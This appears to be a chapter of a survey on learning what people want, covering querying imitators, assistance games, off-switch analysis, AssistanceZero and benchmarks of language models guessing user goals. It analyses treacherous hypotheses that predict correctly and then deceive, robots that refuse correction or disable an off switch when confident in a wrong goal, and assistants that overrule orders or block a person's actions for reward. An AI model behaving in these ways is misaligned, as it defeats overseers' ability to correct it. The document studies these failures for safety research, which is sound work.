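An infinite sum can stay below a fixed limit only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the imitator asks more and more rarely, though it may never stop entirely. If the probability of asking fell as 1/√t, it would satisfy a limit of this kind, but the imitator would still ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

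The limit is extremely loose. For the travel agency, S is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weights, but the imitator asked roughly 487 questions. Choosing a smaller α makes the true model less likely to drop out, but each halving of α makes S eight times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

Another theorem concerns how much more likely an event, such as a disaster, becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues consider this because, they argue, people keep the worst events very rare for good reason. Most earlier theory instead assumes a limit to how bad an outcome can be.

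As long as the true model is among the leaders, the imitator can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 + θ in one step. In the rocket example, θ is 0.7, and the early-braking pilot's 10% chance of keeping her speed becomes 17%. These factors multiply over many steps. If the imitator had a 10% chance of asking on each of ten steps and never asked again, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have at most a 2.6-in-a-million chance under the imitator.

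The theorem guarantees much less than this, because the limit on asking holds only on average. An accident might happen in exactly those unusual runs where the models go on disagreeing for a long time. To be sure that the imitator's chance of causing an event within t steps is below p, the proof requires the demonstrator's own chance to be below

$$p\,e^{-\left(t^{2}S/p\right)^{1/3}}$$

Even if t²S were only a million, the theorem would guarantee that the imitator's chance of causing an accident is below 1% only if the demonstrator's chance were below about 10^−204. The theorem is therefore no practical help with an accident that she would cause once in a billion attempts.

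The guarantee is far more useful for actions the demonstrator would never take. If the true model assigns zero probability to a speed change of 3, the imitator will not make one while that model is among the leaders. The remaining risk is that the model drops out of the leaders, which has a probability of at most α/w.

This theorem also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Christiano's block-stacking robot breaks this assumption because it can't stack as fast as its teacher. A customer who welcomes advice from a person but resents the same advice from a program breaks it too.

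### When the assumptions fail

If the true demonstrator isn't on the list, the imitator may be wrong without asking. Suppose the leading models put the probability of slowing down at 90% and 85%, but the real pilot would slow down only 5% of the time. The imitator slows down unaided 85% of the time and asks only 5% of the time. It detects only disagreement between its models, so it can miss an error they share. Uber's program had a similar problem, since none of the goals it considered for Herzberg was the right one.

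A longer list reduces this risk. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that runs within a time limit and giving shorter programs more weight. But spreading the weight over more models usually leaves less for the true one, so the designer needs a smaller α and the imitator may ask more questions. Cohen and colleagues admit that no model will ever match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

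The method also doesn't cover cases where the demonstrator can't be reached. In the rocket example, the program asks the pilot with 70% probability. If she doesn't reply, the program could rescale its remaining probabilities to total 100%, which would give a 67% chance of slowing down and a 33% chance of keeping its speed. But an early-braking pilot would keep her speed only 10% of the time, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Waiting for her doesn't help either, because a rocket that does nothing keeps its speed.

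Christiano raised a larger version of this problem in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post where Cohen announced the method. If many systems worked this way, they might all stop to ask at the same time.

Even a demonstrator who can be reached may find the questions tiresome. Cohen and colleagues cite a program by Hoque and colleagues that groups its questions, because people often find it easier to take over for several steps in a row than to be interrupted repeatedly. Once the program starts asking, it continues until its estimated error falls well below the level that made it start. It therefore asks more questions overall but interrupts less often.

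Computation is another obstacle. A computer can easily compare half a million models of twelve numbers each, but it can't run every short program at every step. Christiano expected efficient learning programs to run a single hypothesis most of the time. If they do, running many would take much more computation.

A substitute that takes less computation is to train several neural networks and have the imitator ask when they disagree. Menda and colleagues did this in 2019, along with other checks, and found that their imitator became more robust. But one participant in the forum discussion argued that networks trained by the same process tend to behave very similarly. They could all make the same mistake, and the imitator would not ask.

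### Hypotheses with goals of their own

Cohen announced the method as a defence against the possibility that one of the imitator's models of the demonstrator is a program with a goal. That model could predict her correctly for a long time, gain weight, and then make a false prediction when the resulting action would serve its goal. Participants in the discussion called such models treacherous. The querying imitator has some protection because the true model would make a different prediction at that moment, so the imitator would ask the demonstrator.

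Christiano objected that this could take too many questions. If a million treacherous models each chose a different moment to act, the imitator might have to ask a million times. Cohen considered this unrealistic because each early observation would probably rule out a large share of the wrong models, and the treacherous ones would have little reason to spread out their attempts for one another's benefit.

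The number of questions therefore depends on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the true model. Under a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit of length halves a model's weight. Christiano thought that describing the true model might easily take 100 bits more than describing a treacherous one, which would give the treacherous model about 2^100 times as much weight. Cohen guessed that the true model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to predict the demonstrator and also decide when to stop. Neither had a way to calculate the actual ratio.

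### Whether a copied planner keeps its limits

A program could also end up with a goal by imitating someone who has one. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that because people's decisions come from planning, a program that imitates them well will probably contain something like a planner. The program is unlikely to reproduce a person's planning exactly. For example, it might lack the person's limit on how far ahead they plan. Krueger worries that such a program would pursue its ends by dangerous means.

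Suppose an office manager orders 20 boxes of paper a month, which is all she needs and also the most the supplier will sell her. Her orders fit both a planner whose goal is to get enough paper and one whose goal is to get as much as possible. The two would behave differently only if the supplier removed the limit.

This ambiguity may also arise in behavioural cloning, even though it copies only behaviour. Krueger argues that a flexible program may come to represent a planner, since that can be a compact way to predict what a person will do. The querying imitator would ask the manager how much to order if both planners were among its leading models, but if it had only the planner without a limit, it would order as much as it could.

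Krueger was uncertain how much this matters. He acknowledged that small errors in the copy might be harmless and that designers could restrict a program to kinds of model that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter, two of the querying imitator's inventors, later defended imitation in general. Their paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) replies to Krueger and to five related arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They start by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from a person, and a program that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of one.

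One weakness of this argument is that people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they couldn't. Their behaviour doesn't show what they would do with much greater abilities. The argument is strongest for an imitator with roughly human abilities, but that imitator would be safe partly because its abilities were limited, whatever its motives.

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would", so a program that favours simple explanations might choose the first. It would then pursue the goal optimally, which for almost any goal might include taking control of people and resources.

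They reply that an imitator has to explain all of its data. Even if some of the recorded actions were optimal, most would not be, and a model in which people act like humans in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like humans. They add that even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like first taking over the world to be certain of success.

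This is a good reply to the claim about optimal planning, but Krueger's own example is a nearly correct planner that lacks one limit. Cohen and Hutter also discuss near misses, although they say that this version should not be attributed to him. They answer that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced program will probably make any small change that improves the fit.

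That works only if the data favour the change. In the office example, every recorded order fits both planners equally well, so nothing in the data would lead training to correct the wrong one. A planner with no limits at all would often fail to match ordinary records, because it would keep looking for ways to get more paper and the manager doesn't. Krueger's worry is therefore most plausible for limits that never affected the demonstrator's recorded behaviour, such as a limit on the deadly speed changes that the rocket pilots never made.

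### Simulating a goal without pursuing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a program that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must contain a part that can do this reasoning. As Cohen and Hutter understand it, the worry is that this part would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and would then control them.

They reply that the part in question only has to reproduce human reasoning, which is often good but seldom exhaustive. It also has to be given a goal, a set of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and it returns only a plan. For example, to predict a businesswoman, the program might work out which emails she would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers would be made unless something sent those emails.

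The distinction applies to goal recognition in general. The people who watched Baker and colleagues' films had to imagine an alien heading for A, but this didn't make them want to go there. The distinction is less reassuring when a program's predictions control a real email account, because the program then carries out the plans it predicts. Cohen and Hutter's defence is that the plans would still be the kind a human would make.

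An imitator of written text might also misjudge what kind of text it is continuing. In an argument that Cohen and Hutter draw from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, the imitator concludes that its recent output is part of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story, in which the AI takes over the world. Branwen presented this as plausible enough to discuss, but not as likely.

Cohen and Hutter think a program would make this inference only if someone gave it the beginning of such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can describe a character taking over a fictional world but doesn't know how to take over the real one. It might still do real damage if its words controlled something, since people can describe smaller crimes that would work.

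Their other three replies concern goal-directed parts that might arise inside an imitator for other reasons, including the treacherous models that Christiano described.

### Catastrophe and ordinary error

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that is unreliable in a kitchen. If a person spills boiling water once in a thousand trips from the stove, a perfect imitator will spill it just as often. A million copies making one trip each would cause about a thousand spills. An imperfect imitator may also learn to stop halfway if its recordings ended early.

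Ordinary errors are weak evidence of catastrophic risk. For example, if a robot drops plates because its demonstrator did, that doesn't suggest it plans to take control of anyone. The querying imitator could help with both ordinary errors and catastrophic risk, but its guarantees are only relative to the demonstrator, so it will copy her habitual mistakes along with her skills.

Cohen and Hutter also limit their defence to programs that only imitate. They think agents trained to plan far ahead for a reward pose a much greater extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat the two differently. In practice, developers often combine the two kinds of training. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues write that the leading language models began as predictors, which their developers then trained to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from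 the original predictor. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure applied earlier to Christiano's robot.

The paper argues that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the predictor is Bayesian. The rocket example shows roughly why. Suppose the predictor averages its models, and a model with 1% of the weight is certain that the pilot would change speed by 3, while the others rule it out. The average gives this deadly action a probability of 1%. A program that always took it would incur a penalty of only ln 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward for arriving early would outweigh.

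Under the querying imitator's rule, the penalty would be infinite if even one leading model gave the action zero probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The exact querying imitator takes too much computation, so developers would still have to approximate it.

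## A building assistant in Minecraft: acting while the goal is unknown

Unlike an imitator, an assistant that worked towards what a person wants could correct some of her mistakes and do things she can't. But it would have to start helping before it knew what she wanted.

### A reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on.

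At the start, chance picks a situation and a goal θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step t, the human takes an action a^H and the robot takes an action a^R in situation s. Both see what the other did, and both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The best pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_R for the robot, is the one with the highest expected total

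$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In an assistance game, the robot aims from the start to help the person get what she wants, such as her morning coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot instead inferred her reward by inverse reinforcement learning and adopted it as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

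The robot's actions also matter while it is still unsure of the goal. It can do the parts of the job that every likely goal requires, or wait if another observation would be worth the delay. An exact solution to an assistance game accounts for the full value of gathering information, which the robot arm's hindsight method does not.

The robot needs to track only the current situation and its posterior over goals, but finding an exact solution still requires planning with every possible posterior, which is too slow in all but very small games. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

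### A house the assistant can't see

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The world has 1,100 cells, each containing one of ten types of block, including air. The person playing sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the world and the person's actions, and it can't ask questions.

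Placing or removing a block earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the design and −1 if it does the opposite. If a certain block belongs in an empty cell with probability p, placing it there earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Considered alone, the placement is worthwhile only if p is above 50%.

Few placements are that certain at the beginning, but some other actions are. Suppose the assistant is sure that a floor will replace a patch of earth, and thinks four materials are equally likely. Laying any one of them is worth −0.5 on average, while digging out the earth is worth +1. The trained assistant does help this way, watching the person outline the foundation and then digging it out. Digging is useful whatever the rest of the design turns out to be, just as turning the fork downwards is useful before knowing which bite the user wants. Adding decorations requires much more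 specific information.

### Predicting the design and searching ahead

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error learning method. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, and its partner's actions also affected the shared reward, which made it hard to identify which of the assistant's own actions had helped.

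Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped a little. But the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the design separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. In chess, the rules determine what each move does and who has won. In the building game, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on a design the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate four things from the history of the game:

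- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come
- what the person will do next
- which type of block the design has in each cell

The last estimate replaces an impossible list of houses with 11,000 probabilities, ten for each cell. These don't record how cells depend on one another, for example that two windows will probably match. But the reward adds up cell by cell, so they are enough to estimate the reward for a move:

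$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history with the new actions added, and p̂ is the network's prediction of the design. The search tries an action for the assistant, samples a likely action for the person, estimates the reward and continues from there. Training adjusts the network to give more weight to the actions that ranked highest in the search, and to predict the person's actions and the true design more accurately.

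The table shows the results with a simulated builder, on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the builder placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant did just as well with the search switched off, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game. But a version without memory was no help at all, presumably because the evidence about the design is spread over many of the builder's earlier actions.

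### Choosing a simulated builder

An assistant trained with a simulated person may learn to help only that simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of simulated builder with recordings of five people. A noisily rational builder, trained by reinforcement learning, predicted people's actions very poorly and worked too fast, finishing 99% of the house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. A behavioural clone predicted individual actions much better but finished only 41% in that time, because its small errors accumulated.

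The best compromise was a builder that used search to choose among actions suggested by the clone. It had finished 75% after ten minutes. Assistants trained with it also worked well with the other simulated builders, whereas those trained with the reward-seeking builders generally did worst. This supports the earlier objections to modelling people as noisily rational.

With this better builder, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions by about 27%, from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation built only 3% and reduced the builder's actions by about four. It had first learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the design, and then to copy a human expert who was helping. It had only nine recordings of expert help to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with plenty of examples.

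### Building with real people

Sixteen people then each built the same house four times, after a practice round: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and participants didn't know what kind of assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone.

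Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. It had treated her correction as evidence about the whole wall. The eye-tracking arm was much harder to correct.

Mistakes in this game are also unusually easy to fix, since a player can remove a wrong block in one action. An assistant can therefore guess without doing much harm. Guessing would be less welcome when sawing wood, because a wrong cut can't be undone.

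The game is also easier than most real projects because the design never changes. Someone building her own house might see the half-finished walls and decide she wants a bigger window. An assistant that assumed a fixed θ would have to treat her new behaviour as noise, just as Baker and colleagues' model with one fixed goal does.

### Why an uncertain assistant accepts being stopped

An assistant that is unsure of the goal may have a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it continue or switch it off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0 to the human.

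Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise.

| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Defers to a judge who is always right | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Defers to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8 |

A perfect judge prevents the bad outcome and never blocks the good one, so deferring gains 2. The fallible judge prevents most of the harm but also blocks the good action a fifth of the time, so the robot does better to act alone. This holds whenever her error rate is above 2/11, or about 18%.

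Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse for a robot than acting alone, even if the robot is very confident. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either well or badly. If the judge is fallible, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the judge's errors. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

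The judge in the table errs equally often no matter how much is at stake, but people may be more careful when a mistake would be serious. The paper therefore also considers a noisily rational judge, who lets an action worth U continue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βU)). If β is 0.2, she blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 2% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 7.9, so the robot should wait.

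### When the assistant's confidence is mistaken

The case for deferring gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. In the next table, the values are still +10 and −20, and the judge is assumed to err equally often in both cases.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile |
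|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The robot calculates these values from its own probabilities, so a mistake about the goal also affects whether it accepts correction. Suppose it puts the probability of a good outcome at 99%, and the judge errs 5% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it acts without consulting her. If the true probability is 50%, acting loses 5 on average, while deferring would gain 4.25 because the judge would prevent most of the bad outcomes.

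This is a serious limit on the off-switch argument, because an assistant can assign a high posterior probability to one goal even when every goal it considers is wrong, as with the person heading to a place that isn't on the list. The assistant might then refuse correction because it is confident in the wrong goal, even though it calculated the probability correctly.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then be too hesitant to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. In the model, the robot is assumed to learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and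 then decide for itself.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask the same question about orders. They prove that if the robot's model of the human is correct, a robot that infers her preferences from all her orders does at least as well on average as one that obeys each order. The inferring robot does better if she sometimes gives a bad order, because it can recognise the mistake from her earlier orders.

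A wrong model can reverse this advantage. Suppose a car models its passenger as caring only about saving time and fuel. She wants to go past the park, so she orders a route that takes longer and uses more fuel. No weighting of time and fuel makes this the best route, so the car overrules her.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to its first order. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders so far should nearly always follow that order, so if it calculates that it should refuse, its model is probably missing something.

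### Acting in order to be understood

The person can also make the robot's task easier by choosing actions that reveal her goal. Roboticists call a movement legible if it makes its purpose clear to an observer, even if it is less efficient. Someone reaching for the left of two cups might swing her arm further left than necessary. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa published a method for generating such movements, so that people could tell what a robot was trying to do.

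Teaching by demonstration works in a similar way. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

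| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

If she were working alone, she would do best to make two staples. But a robot that expects people to act this way would infer only that θ is below 0.5, and would greatly overestimate her preference for staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of just doing the task well.

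A robot can learn even more if it expects to be taught. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call a person pedagogic if she considers what the robot will infer from her actions, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does this. In their example, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits for a turn when she could have added spinach. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup.

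In a version with four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human made the right meal 97% of the time. The standard method, with a human who ignored the robot's inferences, succeeded 46% of the time. At β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the human's actions were too erratic to convey much.

These results come from calculations in which the human behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. Real partners also have to agree on what their signals mean. A person could press a blue button to ask for the blue object or, if both sides expect it, the red one.

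### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A robot that expects to be taught may read too much into an action that wasn't meant as a signal. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and must infer whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere uses both surfaces equally often, while a person who is teaching walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

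Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees her use the pavement. That chance falls to 33% if the robot assumes she is just going somewhere, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. If she was in fact just going somewhere, a robot that assumed she was teaching has become certain on weak evidence.

Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes that people are not teaching. They prove that a literal robot with a teaching human always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching. Write U(human, robot) for how well a pair does. Then

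$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{ordinary}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{ordinary}, \text{pragmatic})$$

The first step holds because teaching is defined as behaviour that improves on ordinary behaviour when the robot is literal. The second holds because the literal robot responds to ordinary behaviour in the best possible way.

They also tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people, who walked through grids where tiles of three colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants only tried to score points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. Wrongly assuming that people were teaching was again the worse mistake. Even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one, possibly because some people teach much more deliberately than others. Estimating how much each person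 was teaching did not solve the problem.

### Making a robot correctable in one step

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the literal robot is also flawed, because a person may be unable to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

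The person puts her block at the side. This is the only good move for the wide shape, but one of two equally good moves for the tall one. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, a literal robot's posterior is at most

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When b is below 1/3, this is below 50%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So someone who wants the wide shape can't get it, whatever she does.

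A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top, since that takes no extra effort and avoids confusion. If she puts it at the side instead, the robot concludes that she wants the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational and reasons the same way, the robot becomes certain of her goal in one step, whatever its prior.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signalling actions, with no overlap between goals, and signalling must not make the task any harder. Their algorithm checks these conditions and finds the signals. It has to consider every candidate goal, so it couldn't directly handle 10^400 houses.

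They tested the theory by calculation on the block example, without human participants. The results depend on how reliably the person signals. With b at 20% and one choice of settings, the pragmatic robot's posterior probability for the wide shape after a block at the side is 31% if the person's β is 1, 71% if β is 5, and 95% if β is 10.

The same example shows what happens if people don't follow the convention. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, the robot's prior is correct, and nobody makes a move that is bad for her own goal. The table shows how often the pair completes the right shape.

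| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person considers only the task | 80% | 60% |
| Person acts to be understood | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does better overall only if more than half of people act to be understood. It fails half of those who want the tall shape and don't know the convention, but they can succeed next time by putting their block on top. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing to prevent it.

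Lazarski and Fisac prefer the pragmatic robot because it gives people more control over the outcome. This is a good argument for a robot that the same person uses every day, and a weaker one for a robot that strangers use once, especially if its mistakes are hard to undo.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a human and an assistant could both learn over repeated games. It compares their total reward with about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, any total shortfall from that benchmark grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the limit falls to roughly √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and smaller factors, this lowers the limit from 1,000 to 100.

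## Language-model agents that guess what a user wants

Laidlaw and colleagues had to train their building assistant for one game, and it would be useless in a spreadsheet or a kitchen. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text using a vast amount of writing, already has general knowledge about why people do things, so it might recognise goals in many settings without special training. Developers turn language models into agents by giving them tools such as a web browser or a calendar. An agent that guesses wrongly what the user wants can then act on that guess, for example by making the wrong booking.

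### Goal recognition without training

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests whether language models can infer a goal from part of a plan. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no worked examples. For each problem, the model received a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of the plan's actions. It had to divide a total score of 1 among the goals and name the goal or goals it scored highest.

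The problems involved stacks of lettered blocks, delivery trucks, robots at a dock and a simple campus setting with only two candidate goals. The comparison method ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks (unavoidable steps) that appear in the record. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the tests, GPT-4o was older, and GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 were smaller models that anyone can download.

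| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

Qwen 3.5 often returned no answer at all, so its scores are a poor guide to how well it can reason about goals.

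The table makes GPT-OSS look better than it is when there is little evidence, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was anywhere among those named. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. For an assistant that must act on one goal, a stricter measure is how often it would be right if it chose at random from the goals named. That would be 28% of the time with GPT-OSS and 39% with the landmark method. When the whole plan was visible, GPT-OSS did better, at 94% compared with 89%.

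The stricter measure also makes guessing easy to detect. If a model names k of n goals at random, the true goal is among them with probability k/n, and the assistant then picks it with probability 1/k, so the overall chance of success is 1/n for any k. The dock problems had about seven candidates, so guessing would score about 14%. GPT-4o scored 13% on them after seeing complete plans, which averaged about 52 actions.

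GPT-5.4 made better use of the evidence but ruled out goals faster than the evidence justified. When the share of visible actions rose from 10% to 30%, it cut the number of goals it named from 4.6 to 2.0, and the true goal was among them less often. In one problem it correctly narrowed the list to four goals, then chose a single wrong one. The additional actions still helped, because a pick from the shorter list was more likely to be right than a pick from the longer one (22% compared with 15%).

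The paper attributes GPT-4o's flat results to reliance on prior knowledge about these settings, but the results show only that GPT-4o gained little from more evidence. Its explanations sometimes identified a relevant block that its scores didn't reflect, and it tended to favour the first goal listed. Neither pattern has much to do with knowledge of what people usually want. A better test of the paper's explanation would give the objects and actions meaningless names, which the paper leaves for later work.

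The instructions also made the task needlessly hard by not mentioning that actions might be missing from the record. The record could show someone putting down a block that nobody had picked up. GPT-OSS sometimes ignored such gaps, but in one case it answered that nothing could be inferred and scored all the goals equally. Qwen 3.5 labelled one sequence impossible and stopped.

GPT-OSS also wrote more, producing about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so most of the additional text was probably reasoning that GPT-OSS did before answering. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra reasoning.

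### Watching someone's screen

An assistant on a real computer has no short list of possible goals and no formal description of what people can do. It also has to decide whether the user wants help at all. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this using more than 500 hours of real computer use. The volunteers, mostly students, let a program take a screenshot every second and could delete anything they didn't want to share.

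The recordings contain 28,528 events, each a stretch of time in one application. In about a quarter of them, the person was using an AI chatbot. Tang and colleagues treat the moments when people turned to a chatbot as moments when they needed help, and compare them with similar-looking moments when they didn't. A model has to predict from the previous five minutes of activity whether the user needs help now and, if so, what kind.

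Without further training, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered the first question correctly 64.4% of the time. The published scores imply that people needed help in half the test moments, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini nearly always predicted that the user needed help, so it detected 96% of the needs but was right only 55% of the time overall.

Tang and colleagues also report F1, the measure used to test GRAIL. A program that always offered help, regardless of what was on the screen, would score 66.7% on this test. Most of the untrained models scored between 66% and 71%, which is hardly better.

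The even split also hides how often such an assistant would interrupt people for no reason. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores imply that it detected 81% of the needs but also offered help at 52% of the other moments. If people need help at only one moment in four, the share of its offers that come at the right time is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.81}{0.25 \times 0.81 + 0.75 \times 0.52} \approx 34\%$$

By Horvitz's rule, an offer with a 34% chance of being wanted is worth making only if a welcome offer does about twice as much good as an unwelcome one does harm. The true chance could be higher, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose comparison moments that were hard to tell apart from moments of real need. It could also be lower, because people may need help much less often than one moment in four.

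Predicting which of 16 kinds of help was wanted was harder, and the best untrained result was 38%. Looking up information made up 35% of all chatbot use in the recordings, so a program that always predicted this would do nearly as well if the test had the same mix.

### What the person's history adds

As in the example of the walker who prefers the park, information about the person's habits improved both predictions. In one version, the program counted how often a user had sought help in each application, and for what, and added these counts to the model's instructions. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 60% on when to help, and from 31% to 40% on what kind of help to offer.

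Training on real recordings helped more than training on examples written by a language model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, improved from 57% to 74% at deciding when to help after training on 741 real examples. The same number of model-written examples raised it only to 62%.

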